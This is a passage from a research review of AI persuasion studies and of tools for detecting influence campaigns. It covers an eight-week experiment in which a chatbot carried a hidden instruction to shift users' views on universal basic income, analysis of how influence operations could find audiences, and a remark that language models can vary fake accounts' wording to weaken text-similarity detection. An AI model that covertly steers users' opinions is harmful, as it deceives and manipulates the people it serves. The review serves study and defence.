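The reward model is the most informative case for defensive tools. It was trained on far more persuasion data than a typical audience map contains, yet giving it information about the participant made little difference. One reason could be the limited choice of drafts, which did not let it give one person a story and another statistics. Another is that the unpersonalized model also got information about participants during the conversation, as they revealed much of what they thought and why. The 0.43 pp is therefore the benefit of having that information in advance. Advance information could help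 more with a one-way message, although the GPT-4 studies found no sign of this.

The election experiments by Lin and colleagues show how a missing comparison group can mislead. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) recounts that in three of them, every participant talked with a chatbot that tailored its answers to their political preferences, and a later analysis ranked personalization as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a group without personalization and found no significant difference. The well-known experiment in which AI dialogues reduced conspiracy beliefs also lacked this comparison group, since all of its persuasive conversations were personalized.

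### Choosing a tested message for each group

In most of these studies, a language model had to guess from a profile what would appeal to someone. A campaign could instead measure it. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, combined tests of messages with machine learning, which Argyle and colleagues describe as a way to find messages that persuade some demographic groups more than others. The approach works like this:

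1. Show several messages to a test sample and measure how much each one changes opinions.
2. Use the results to predict the effect of each message on each kind of person.
3. Send new people the message with the highest predicted effect for someone like them.

Choosing the best message for each group clearly helped on one policy but not on another, as expected from the arithmetic above. Different groups respond best to different arguments on some issues, but when one argument is best for nearly everyone, a campaign gains nothing by sorting its audience. A campaign can tell which kind of issue it faces only from data on how people respond to the messages, not from a profile of the audience.

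Finding the best message for each group requires testing on many people. Suppose the effects of two messages differ by 1 percentage point within a group, and opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher needs about 2 × 25² × 2.8² / 1² = 9,800 people per message in that group. Measuring opinions beforehand reduces the number, but every additional group needs its own sample. With too few people, the message that tests best in a group may have done so only by chance.

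### When the profile is wrong

Personalization can also make a message worse. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed Americans six short social media posts, each asking for donations to a different cancer charity. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and people wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a person who differed from the reader on all four. Participants could divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities.

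In the first experiment, with 658 participants, wrongly personalized posts attracted smaller donations than the others, and correct personalization had no clear advantage over generic posts. The penalty is not very secure. In a second analysis, which allowed for the fact that money given to one charity cannot go to another, the overall effect of personalization fell just short of statistical significance. The second experiment, with 642 participants, had a different pattern:

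| Second experiment | Generic | Correctly personalized | Wrongly personalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bonus donated per post, all writers | 11.1% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Persuasiveness rating of AI posts (1 to 7) | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.55 |
| Reaction to AI posts (−1 dislike, +1 like) | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

This time, correct personalization raised donations, and wrong personalization did no worse than a generic post. The AI posts were the same as before, but the new human writers were members of the public who competed for a prize by writing personalized posts for people like themselves. They may have written better personalized posts than the students in the first experiment, but it is not possible to tell from the data whether the gain came from them.

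The ratings of the AI posts show the problem with using mismatched messages as the comparison. Posts personalized with a correct profile were rated no higher than generic posts, while posts personalized with a wrong profile were rated 0.38 points lower. A study that compared only correct and wrong personalization would have reported this difference as a gain from personalization.

Because of this penalty, the accuracy of a campaign's data matters as well as its detail. If a correct profile adds 0.5 pp and a wrong one subtracts 1 pp, personalization has a net benefit only when more than two-thirds of the profiles are right. In practice, most wrong profiles would not have all four traits wrong, so the penalty would presumably be smaller.

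### Personal details that bear on the decision

Two 2026 experiments with GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, produced opposite results. Both kept the AI's arguments the same and varied only how it related them to the participant.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) asked 240 people to rank three anonymous pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. Participants then discussed the ranking with an AI that argued for an order assigned in advance, and they could revise their answers. For one group, the AI adapted its style to each person's personality, for example by using exclamation marks with extraverts. For another, it tied each argument to facts about the person's life, such as their job, income, household or values. A third group got both kinds of personalization, and a fourth got neither.

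Among people who heard arguments that used facts about their lives, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. These arguments also roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's order. Style had no reliable effect. Participants noticed that the AI had influenced them more but did not rate it as more correct or trustworthy, so satisfaction surveys would not have detected the change.

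Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people to make a decision about the budget for a fictional city's flood barriers. An AI then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. In the personalized version, the AI said it would explain its points through the participant's work, studies or hobbies, and used analogies from those fields. When the AI's tone was neutral, personalization reduced its persuasive effect by about 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When the tone was warm, with praise and emojis, personalization did not reduce the effect, but the combination was no more persuasive than a neutral AI without personalization. The share of people who changed their decision was about the same in every group.

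A likely explanation is that income and time horizon are good reasons to prefer one investment to another, whereas a love of gardening has no bearing on a flood budget. The analogies also made the answers about 21 words longer without adding an argument, and Yazan and colleagues suggest that this padding diluted the rest. Older research on health advice, where a reader's own habits are directly relevant, is consistent with relevance being what matters. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 57 studies which found that printed materials changed health behaviour more when they were tailored to readers' characteristics and behaviour.

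The stock experiment probably overstates what a political campaign could gain from personalization. Its three companies were about equally attractive, so participants could easily change their minds, and the AI could use only the figures and arguments on their screens. An unpersonalized AI with more facts might have made up some of the difference. Still, the result is a reason not to treat 0.43 pp as a ceiling for every subject. A campaign about a benefit cut or a local factory closure could also connect its argument to a person's own circumstances.

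### Body signals and past posts

Personal data can also come from sensors. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people wear a virtual reality headset while GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, argued against their opinions. The model received their heart rate and pupil size in half of the conversations, and participants did not know this at first. Opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and in 12 of 46 without them.

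The difference is large, but the study is very small, and the signals came with additional instructions. Only the model that received the signals was also told to infer the person's state and adjust its tone. It asked fewer questions and made more statements, which might be more persuasive even without data on the person's pulse. To separate the effect of the signals from that of the instructions, researchers would have to give the model the same instructions with another person's signals.

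Past posts are easier for an influence operation to obtain. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) used them defensively, to write replies to toxic comments on Reddit. They tried 36 combinations of training and context with a small model from 2023. Raters found replies more persuasive when the model had seen the preceding conversation and some of the user's earlier comments, but several other combinations made the replies worse. The raters were not the people whose behaviour the replies were meant to change. Cima and colleagues describe a field experiment in which replies tailored to a hateful post could increase toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts.

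### Why the results conflict

Weak comparison groups explain part of the disagreement. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write messages in the language of the reader's own party, in that of the opposing party (a weak comparison), or without any role (a stronger one). Across all 4,955 participants, writing as the reader's party had no significant advantage over either alternative. On some issues, however, the result depended on the comparison. For messages against vaccine mandates, writing as the reader's party had a 3.7 pp advantage over writing as the opposing party but was no better than writing without a role. For messages claiming that American elections are rigged, the advantage was 4.3 pp over the opposing party and 2.6 pp over the message without a role, but the smaller difference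 was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

Poor profile data could be another reason. Teeny and Matz, in a published response to the microtargeting experiment, argue that age or party will not help unless people regard these traits as important to who they are, and that personality or moral values should work better. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that their result does not show that personalization is ineffective, and describe it as a possible lower bound. GPT-4 may also have used the data badly. In the role-play experiment, readers identified the party that the model was imitating only 46% of the time, and the researchers suspect that the model wrote in stereotypes. But better data has not reliably produced better results. Participants' own explanations of their views, which are more specific than any demographic profile, added less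 than a point in the 2025 experiments. Matching the AI's style to personality had no effect on the stock rankings.

People may differ little in which argument works on them. Argyle and colleagues had a model summarize the main argument of every message and found that the generic and personalized messages made largely the same arguments. Salvi and colleagues likewise found no clear difference in language between GPT-4's debates with and without personal data. Either the models failed to find the argument that would suit each person, or an argument better than the generic one seldom existed. Research on human-made political advertising supports the second explanation. In 59 experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, which Argyle and colleagues cite, ads had small effects regardless of the message or who saw it.

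Most of these experiments also lasted only minutes. People who talk with the same chatbot for months reveal more about themselves than they would in any questionnaire, and the chatbot could learn which arguments they reject. Short exposure cannot explain why the studies disagree, because those that found gains were short as well. But the small effects may not generalize to a persuader that learns about one person over weeks, which none of these experiments tested.

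## Field studies of AI persuasion in ordinary use

In the paid experiments, researchers chose the topic and participants agreed to discuss it. Outside a study, a persuader first has to start the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports the most informative test of what happens when users choose their own topics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested whether a company could steer its users' political opinions by quietly changing its chatbot's instructions.

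### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

The researchers built a chatbot platform with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, so that people could use it as they would use ChatGPT or Claude. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. In the summer of 2026 they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For four weeks the researchers paid participants to do tasks such as planning trips, to get them used to the platform. They then divided 3,160 active users at random into three groups:

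- The control group (1,106 people) used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks.
- The covert group (1,422) used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone without conditions.
- The single-conversation group (632) used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey.

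The hidden instruction allowed the chatbot to raise UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the user was already discussing a related topic, such as jobs, taxes or poverty. A second model deleted closing paragraphs in which the mention seemed forced.

Velez and colleagues chose UBI because they expected people to be easy to persuade about it. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, politicians from both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and it fits naturally into conversations about work and money. An AI company might also want to promote it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

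After eight weeks, covert persuasion had shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.069. One open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The researchers also counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes vote in a hypothetical referendum. On that measure, covert persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and one open conversation shifted it by 21 points. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect was growing.

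### Rare exposure or weak messages

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see an argument about UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the covert group never saw a mention of UBI. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

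If low exposure alone explained the small average effect, the people the argument did reach should have moved about as much as those who had the open conversation. People in the covert group were 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. Assuming that the instruction affected only people who had such a conversation because of it, the researchers estimated the effect on them at 0.068 standard deviations (about 0.034 / 0.51, allowing for rounding). That is twice the group average but less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. Missed exposure therefore explains a factor of two and leaves a more than fivefold difference unexplained.

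| Comparison | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the covert group | 0.034 |
| Only those whom the covert argument reached | 0.068 |
| The same, for people with an opening for UBI in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| Covertly slanted chatbot, with participants paid to discuss its subject | 0.17 |
| One open conversation about UBI | 0.36 |

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how little the chatbot said about UBI. Its sentences naming UBI came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Timing may matter too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, while a passing mention could be weeks old. The estimate of 0.14 for people with a recent opening for UBI fits this explanation. But these people had chosen what to talk about, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

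A hidden instruction to persuade can have a moderate effect when people spend a conversation on its subject, so hiding the aim does not seem to be what makes covert persuasion weak. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had a secret instruction to argue that social media benefits mental health. Compared with a balanced chatbot, this version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later and had practically disappeared after nine.

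Velez and colleagues also tested whether more exposure meant more persuasion. They replayed each person's earlier conversations through the covert chatbot to predict how often it would find an opening to persuade them. The third of users with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, yet they were no more persuaded. This is only weak evidence that exposure doesn't matter, because even the top third averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations. If each one had the same effect, the top third would have moved by about 0.05 standard deviations and the bottom third by 0.02, and the experiment was too small to detect that difference reliably.

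### What users noticed, and what a company could still do

Even with this restrained chatbot, the covert group agreed somewhat more than the control group that the platform was biased (by 0.12 points on a five-point scale) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they trusted it as much and sent about as many messages. The instruction therefore changed people's opinion of the chatbot more than their opinion of UBI. A chatbot that argued more forcefully would presumably put users off more, and outsiders could detect the bias by regularly sending it the same questions.

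The experiment covered one issue, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more polarized one. They also paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, which may have given the chatbot more chances to persuade them than ordinary use would. On the other hand, they changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a determined company could also train the model to be more persuasive, steer its web searches towards slanted sources, or have it bring up politics more often. Participants also knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material, which could have put them on guard.

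A tiny effect can still matter if it costs almost nothing to produce and reaches enough people. When a provider changes one instruction, the change reaches all its users, so in the formula for cost per point, the number of people reached (*N*) is very large and the cost (*C*) is close to zero. Most influence operations reach fewer people and cost more to run.

### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

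A chatbot has its best chance to persuade when users raise politics themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 American conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week of September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Users asked whom or what to vote for in only about one in 10,000 conversations. At these rates, somebody with ten conversations a week would have one about elections or voting about every twenty weeks.

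On the researchers' own platform, 0.74% of conversations during the eight weeks concerned the midterm elections, close to Anthropic's figure. Individual issues often came up less, with abortion in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5%, which is why universal basic income had seemed a promising subject.

The share of AI conversations about politics rises sharply just before people vote. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of American conversations with Claude on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the September share. Because persuasive effects fade within months, these late conversations are the most likely to influence a vote.

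Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* describes the same pattern, though it also relies on Anthropic's data. But in judicial races and on ballot measures, people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide. Voters usually know little about these contests, so they tend to be easier to sway. A biased chatbot could therefore have more influence on an obscure local contest than on a presidential race, although nobody has tested this in the field.

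### Personalized advertisements on Meta

An operation without its own chatbot can reach people through advertising. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI personalization makes advertisements more effective on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram. The researchers used language models from 2024 to write advertisements for a travel article in *The Guardian*, aimed at women, men, people aged 18 to 24, or people over 55. Some versions adapted the tone to the audience, some added a theme such as nostalgia for older readers, and some emphasized parts of the article that suited the audience. The researchers compared these versions with a generic text and a picture alone.

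None of the three kinds of personalization reliably increased the share of people who liked, shared, saved or commented on the advertisement. Among people over 55, adapting the tone seemed to reduce engagement; 14% of those who saw that version interacted with it, compared with 19% for the generic text. Between about 480 and 820 people saw each version, so the test could easily have missed a gain of three or four percentage points.

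Personalized versions tended to be cheaper. In each group, the best one cost one to three euro cents less per interaction than the generic text, which cost 12 to 15 cents. Some of this saving may be luck, because the comparison picks the best of three personalized versions after the fact. Meta's testing tool also does not assign people to advertisements completely at random, since each version gets a separate audience but an algorithm still selects the people within it who are predicted to respond. A like for a travel article is also a poor measure of persuasion, so the experiment is better evidence about the interactions advertisers pay for than about changes in opinion.

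El Fraihi and colleagues also asked 800 people in an online survey which versions they preferred. Men, women and young adults most often chose the generic text, but it did no better than the others on Meta. An operation that tested its messages only in surveys could likewise misjudge which ones would work best.

In a further experiment, the researchers set no audience at all and let Meta decide who would see each advertisement. Meta's system predicts who will engage partly from the advertisement's content, so changing the words can change the audience:

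| Text | Group measured | Share with picture alone | Share with this text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone adapted for men | Men | 62.7% | 64.2% |
| Tone adapted for women | Men | 62.7% | 54.4% |
| Article details chosen for young adults | Ages 18–24 | 40.9% | 49.1% |
| Tone adapted for older adults | Over 55 | 14.1% | 8.1% |

The baseline had no text, so some of these shifts could come from adding any text at all. The gap of nearly ten points between the versions for men and women is better evidence that the wording matters. An advertiser can therefore roughly select who sees an ad without having its own audience data, because the platform makes the predictions. This makes a defender's map of age and gender groups less valuable to an attacker. But the advertiser cannot fully control the result. The text written for older people reached a smaller share of them than the picture alone did.

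### Personalized assistants over several days

A chatbot that remembers its users could become more influential as it gathers information about them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea at Google DeepMind. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot for advice about their relationships. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile of each user based on a long questionnaire, and a third group's had no personal information.

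In all three groups, participants came to see the chatbot as more competent and more useful, felt closer to it, and became more willing to take its advice. Personalization made little difference. Average closeness was 4.16 without personal information, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the questionnaire. On the first day, participants with a personalized chatbot were less willing to take its advice than those without one, perhaps because it had too much information about them too soon. But the memory group's chatbot had nothing stored yet, so its instructions to personalize must have been at least partly responsible.

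Memory may have had two modest effects. The rate at which participants revealed personal details rose faster with the chatbot that remembered them, and in a task on the last day they accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions. These results were exploratory and not corrected for the number of tests. If they hold up, a persuader could gain both data and influence by keeping people talking. However, the study lasted only five days, and the chatbot gave advice on assigned topics rather than arguing for a political position.

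The results suggest that familiarity can increase trust without a detailed profile. It is less clear whether trust then makes people easier to persuade. In the UBI experiment, covert persuasion had an effect of 0.060 standard deviations on people who already trusted the platform and 0.021 on the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

### Warnings that reduce persuasion

In survey experiments, a few sentences of warning make conversations with AI noticeably less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans who held views that most academic economists reject, such as the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's sources. The strongest warning also described possible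 political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and showed him with a politician from that party.

Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the strongest warning. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34% without a warning and 22% with the strongest one. People who had seen the strongest warning also wrote more and argued back more.

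The chatbot in this experiment had instructions to be truthful, so the warning made people less receptive to accurate information. An influence operation could use the same tactic by accusing a reliable source of partisan bias.

A warning can also omit party politics. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told participants in two experiments that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side. The warning reduced opinion change by 48% (95% interval, 37% to 60%) among 3,208 Americans. Telling people which side the model would argue for had no clear additional benefit. Trust in AI in general fell by less than one point out of 100, which could be due to chance.

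The 48% figure depends on how the results are averaged. Warnings reduced the change by 2.1 points, and the average change without a warning was 8.4 points, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter. The average without a warning is very uncertain, and the calculations weight the experiments differently, so "between a quarter and a half" may be a safer summary.

Telling people that a text comes from AI doesn't seem to be enough to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read a policy message with a label naming an AI expert, a label naming a human expert, or no label. The AI label did not make the message less persuasive. One explanation is that a label identifies the author but gives no reason to suspect a motive. A warning about motives can give that reason, but people have to see it before they talk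 to the AI. A chatbot company or a school could show them one. An influence operation that uses fake human accounts will not, and its targets may never realize that a general lesson about AI applies to their conversation.

### Covert campaigns have to find an audience

The result of 0.034 standard deviations does not estimate what an influence operation could achieve. In the UBI experiment, the chatbot had to disguise its argument as a passing remark. An influence operation usually hides who is speaking and can argue openly. It can run an open-weight model post-trained for persuasion, post where people are already discussing its subject, and replace exposed accounts. It has no subscribers to lose, and regular tests of commercial chatbots would not detect it.

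Unlike a chatbot provider, a fake account has no existing audience. Velez and colleagues had the backing of two universities and offered payment, yet fewer than one in 1,000 of the voters they emailed enrolled. A fake account has to attract strangers without university backing or payment, then keep their attention long enough to make an argument.

When few of the people an operation contacts engage with it, it has far more to gain from getting more of them to talk than from improving its arguments. Suppose 1% of the people it contacts have a conversation that moves them by 10 percentage points (pp). The average effect across everyone contacted is then 0.1 pp. Adding the 0.43 pp that Hackenburg and colleagues measured for personalization in 2025 would raise this average to about 0.104 pp, while getting 1.5% of people to talk would raise it to 0.15 pp.

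Audience analysis could therefore help an attacker more with finding where people will listen than with deciding what to tell them. The replayed conversations in the UBI experiment were a form of audience analysis, and they predicted who would hear the argument more often but not who would be more persuaded by it. A map of who already discusses a subject might have the same limitation, because the people who raise politics most tend to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change.

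## Technical studies of the tools that map narratives and audiences

Defenders need several programs, run in sequence, to map who discusses or believes what. Each program works from the output of the one before, so an early mistake carries through to the final map.

| Stage | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting posts | Keywords, accounts, languages, dates | Posts that may be relevant | Misses people who use other words or never post |
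| Grouping posts into narratives (recurring storylines) | Text of the posts | Sets of posts that tell the same story | Confuses criticism with conspiracy theory |
| Finding coordinated accounts | Who shared what, and when | A score for each account | Flags enthusiastic real people |
| Inferring traits | A person's profile, posts and contacts | Likely age, politics or values | Guesses from too little text |
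| Dividing the audience by response | Replies, shares and inferred traits | Groups that react alike | Leaves out people who react silently |
| Estimating susceptibility | Traits and past responses | A prediction of who will believe a message | Mistakes a reaction for a change of belief |

If three of these stages are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

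Researchers usually report two kinds of accuracy. Precision is the share of a tool's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the tool finds. The F-score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A tool with a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.79 has an F-score of 0.87, and a perfect tool has an F-score of 1.

### INCAS and its five technical areas

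The U.S. Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried to build most of this sequence in a programme called Influence Campaign Awareness and Sensemaking, which it announced in 2020 and has since completed. According to *INCAS*, DARPA's web page for the programme, analysts had previously searched for keywords, read hundreds or thousands of documents, and followed audiences with tools made for marketing. Slow campaigns were hard to spot early because they stayed below the volume at which platforms label a topic as trending.

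Kettler (2020), in *INfluence Campaign Awareness & Sensemaking (INCAS)*, a set of slides for bidders, divided the work into five technical areas:

| Area | Task | Target for the final phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Influence indicators | Find messages with an agenda, an appeal to a moral or divisive concern, or strong emotion | F-score above 0.9 for finding the messages, 0.8 for extracting the indicators |
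| 2. Population response | Group the people who respond, infer their traits, and link traits to indicators | F-score above 0.9 for demographic traits, 0.8 for psychographic ones; links more than 80% accurate |
| 3. Campaign modelling | Help analysts connect messages and responses over time | Analysts do better by at least 0.8 standard deviations |
| 4. Data and test platform | Supply posts and news in English and two other languages | Data from a real user's scenario |
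| 5. Evaluation | Test the other teams' tools | |

The programme's manager set these goals before the work began, so they don't show what the tools achieved. The lower target for psychographic traits (values and worldviews) suggests DARPA expected them to be harder to infer than age or sex.

The slides give the example of a blog against American military bases. Its agenda is that the United States is poisoning the country and should pay reparations, its concerns include pollution and sovereignty, and its emotion is outrage. Tools from the first area would extract these from the text, and tools from the second would look for groups that respond strongly to such messages and what their members have in common.

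DARPA's *Influence Campaign Awareness and Sensemaking (INCAS) Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) told bidders to form audience groups from people's responses. A marketing tool might measure how everyone aged 20 to 29 reacts, whereas an INCAS tool would first find people who react alike, whatever their age, and then look for traits they share. When DARPA (2021) announced the research teams, it explained the underlying hypothesis that worldviews, morals and values should correlate more strongly with responses to geopolitical influence than personality and demographics do.

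The second area's tools had to use a message's features to estimate the traits of the people who would respond to it, and use a group's traits to estimate which message features it would respond to. A defender can use the first kind of prediction to work out whom a campaign is reaching. The second is closer to what a campaign planner would want, because it goes from an audience to a kind of message.

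### The limits DARPA set

DARPA restricted the programme in four ways:

- The teams studied influence on populations outside the United States.
- They could not engage with the population under study, for example by placing an advertisement to see who reacted. With approval, they could survey other relevant samples.
- Simulations and "what if" questions were out of scope.
- The programme tracked groups of varying size, not named individuals.

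Some of these limits apply to the programme more than to the software. DARPA wanted tools that would work on many topics and populations, so nothing technical confines them to foreign audiences. The group limit is also weaker than it sounds, because a tool has to infer the traits of individual people before it can describe the group, and anyone who holds the intermediate files has a profile of each person. Kettler's slides describe a plan to score that inference user by user.

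The ban on engagement limits what analysts can learn from the tools. Only a controlled experiment can show which group is more persuadable. An analyst can see from posts alone that one group reacts more strongly to a message than another, but that group may have seen the message more often or already been angry about the subject.

DARPA chose teams from three universities and several companies. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *USC intelligence experts join Protagonist in DARPA INCAS project* reports that the University of Southern California and the company Protagonist each received a $5.4 million contract. Some of the research is public and includes accuracy measurements, though not always for the abilities DARPA set as targets.

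### Grouping posts into narratives

An older system from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, shows how the early stages fit together. Smith, Kao and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic detection of influential actors in disinformation networks*, applied it to the French presidential election of 2017:

1. They collected 28 million Twitter posts from nearly a million accounts over 30 days, using keywords such as the candidates' names.
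2. A topic model, a program that finds words which tend to occur together, sorted posts into topics. Analysts picked out the interesting ones, including a rumour about offshore bank accounts.
3. A classifier scored each account on how closely it resembled known influence accounts.
4. The researchers drew a network of who had retweeted whom on the chosen topic.
5. A statistical model estimated how much each account had contributed to the topic's spread.

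The second step relies on human judgement, because a topic model produces lists of words and an analyst decides which list amounts to a hostile narrative. The model cannot distinguish a coordinated rumour from a subject that many people are discussing for good reasons.

Newer classifiers can make part of that distinction from the text. Revilla, Fernández-de-Retana and colleagues (2026), in *A Counterfactual Graph Approach to Oppositional Narrative Analysis*, trained one to separate conspiracy theories from ordinary criticism in English Telegram messages about COVID-19. It extracts the people, institutions and things in a message, links them in a network, and classifies the message from that network. A second program explains each decision by estimating how much each item contributed and removing those that made no difference. On average, it could remove three-quarters of the network without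 changing the classification, which leaves a moderator fewer items to check.

On 1,000 test messages, the classifier had F-scores of 0.895 for conspiracy theories and 0.945 for criticism, or about 72 mistakes. The best earlier system scored 0.894 and 0.944, so the new classifier's advantages are its explanations and smaller model rather than its accuracy. All the messages were about one subject on one platform, so the test doesn't show how the classifier would handle a new rumour about, say, a military base. It also classifies messages only by their content, so it can't detect an organised campaign when a paid operator posts the same text as a sincere believer.

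Connecting separate events into a storyline is harder to test because readers disagree about what the story is. In *Interactive Narrative Analytics*, Keith (2026) argues for tools that learn from an analyst's corrections to the storyline. The goal is for these tools to handle thousands of documents at a time, a small fraction of the 28 million posts in the French collection. Keith also lists the lack of standard evaluation methods as a major obstacle. Without such methods, there is no single accuracy figure for how well programs build storylines.

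### Finding coordinated accounts

Smith and colleagues report a precision of 96% and a recall of 79% for their account classifier, but those figures depend on the test data. The known influence accounts came from Twitter's archive, so the test measured how well the classifier finds accounts like those Twitter had already caught. The known harmless accounts belonged to mainstream media, and these are probably easier to recognise as harmless than the accounts of passionate private citizens. The remaining labels came from simple rules about behaviour.

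Precision also falls when influence accounts are rare. Suppose a classifier finds 79% of them and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary accounts. The result depends heavily on where it runs:

| | Test sample | Whole platform |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts examined | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Influence accounts among them | 200 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 158 | 79 |
| Ordinary accounts wrongly flagged | 8 | 999 |
| Precision | 95% | 7% |

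The same tool goes from almost always right to wrong about thirteen times in fourteen. Smith and colleagues scored only the accounts that took part in one suspicious narrative, which should reduce the problem because influence accounts are probably more common in that group.

Other tools look for accounts that behave too much alike. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, University of Southern California, 2023) compares accounts on five kinds of behaviour: retweeting the same posts, sharing the same links, using the same sequence of hashtags, retweeting the same people within seconds, and writing similar text. Sharing a rare link counts for more than sharing a popular one, because two strangers seldom find the same obscure page by chance.

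Earlier methods connected pairs of extremely similar accounts and discarded the rest. Luceri and colleagues tested these methods on operations from six countries or groups of countries. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a tool scores a random influence account higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. With their usual settings, the older methods scored between 0.47 and 0.61. Luceri and colleagues instead combined all five behaviours in one network and looked for accounts with many connections to other well-connected accounts, which raised the AUC to 0.84. A classifier trained on the shape of the network reached 0.95, with an F-score of 0.83.

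The comparison may make the new method look somewhat better than it is, because an account with more posts has more chances to match another. The researchers had the complete history of the influence accounts but at most 100 posts from each ordinary user. In the Chinese data, influence accounts averaged about 2,700 posts each and ordinary accounts averaged 46.

Even then, similar text was the weakest of the five clues, with an AUC of 0.52 at its best setting. Language models can word each fake account's posts differently, so this clue is probably weaker now. Shared links and shared targets are harder to disguise, because an operation needs its accounts to promote the same things.

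The MIT system's last step estimates each account's impact. It compares the number of posts on a narrative across the network with the number that would have appeared if that account had stayed out. Nobody can observe the second number, so a model estimates it, allowing for popularity and for the tendency of similar people to follow one another. The method picked out influential accounts that simple counts of posts or followers missed. But it measures impact only by further posts, so an account could have a high impact without changing anyone's mind.

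### A "periodic table" for populations

The University of Illinois' *Anatomy of Conflict*, the web page of an INCAS team, describes the team's aim of giving each person or population a position in a space with only a few dimensions. The position was meant to accurately predict responses to different types of influence, much as an element's place in the periodic table roughly predicts how it will react.

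Some of the same researchers had already built a map of this kind. In *Unsupervised Belief Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2021) placed users and posts together in a three-dimensional space. Their program uses only who posted or shared what, not the text of the posts, and moves users close to the posts they share. Each axis comes to represent a set of beliefs, and a person can score high on more than one.

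To estimate whether a user would share a post, the program multiplies the user's coordinate by the post's on each axis, adds the products, and converts the sum *s* to a value between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). For a user at (2, 0, 0), a post at (1.5, 0, 0) gives a sum of 3 and a value of 0.95, while a post at (0, 1.5, 0) gives a sum of 0 and a value of 0.5. Because no coordinate is negative, the value can't fall below 0.5, so the values are better for ranking posts than as literal probabilities.

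The researchers tested whether the map puts people and posts on the correct side of a dispute:

| Data | F-score for users | F-score for posts or bills |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter posts after the 2020 U.S. election | 0.88 | 0.73 |
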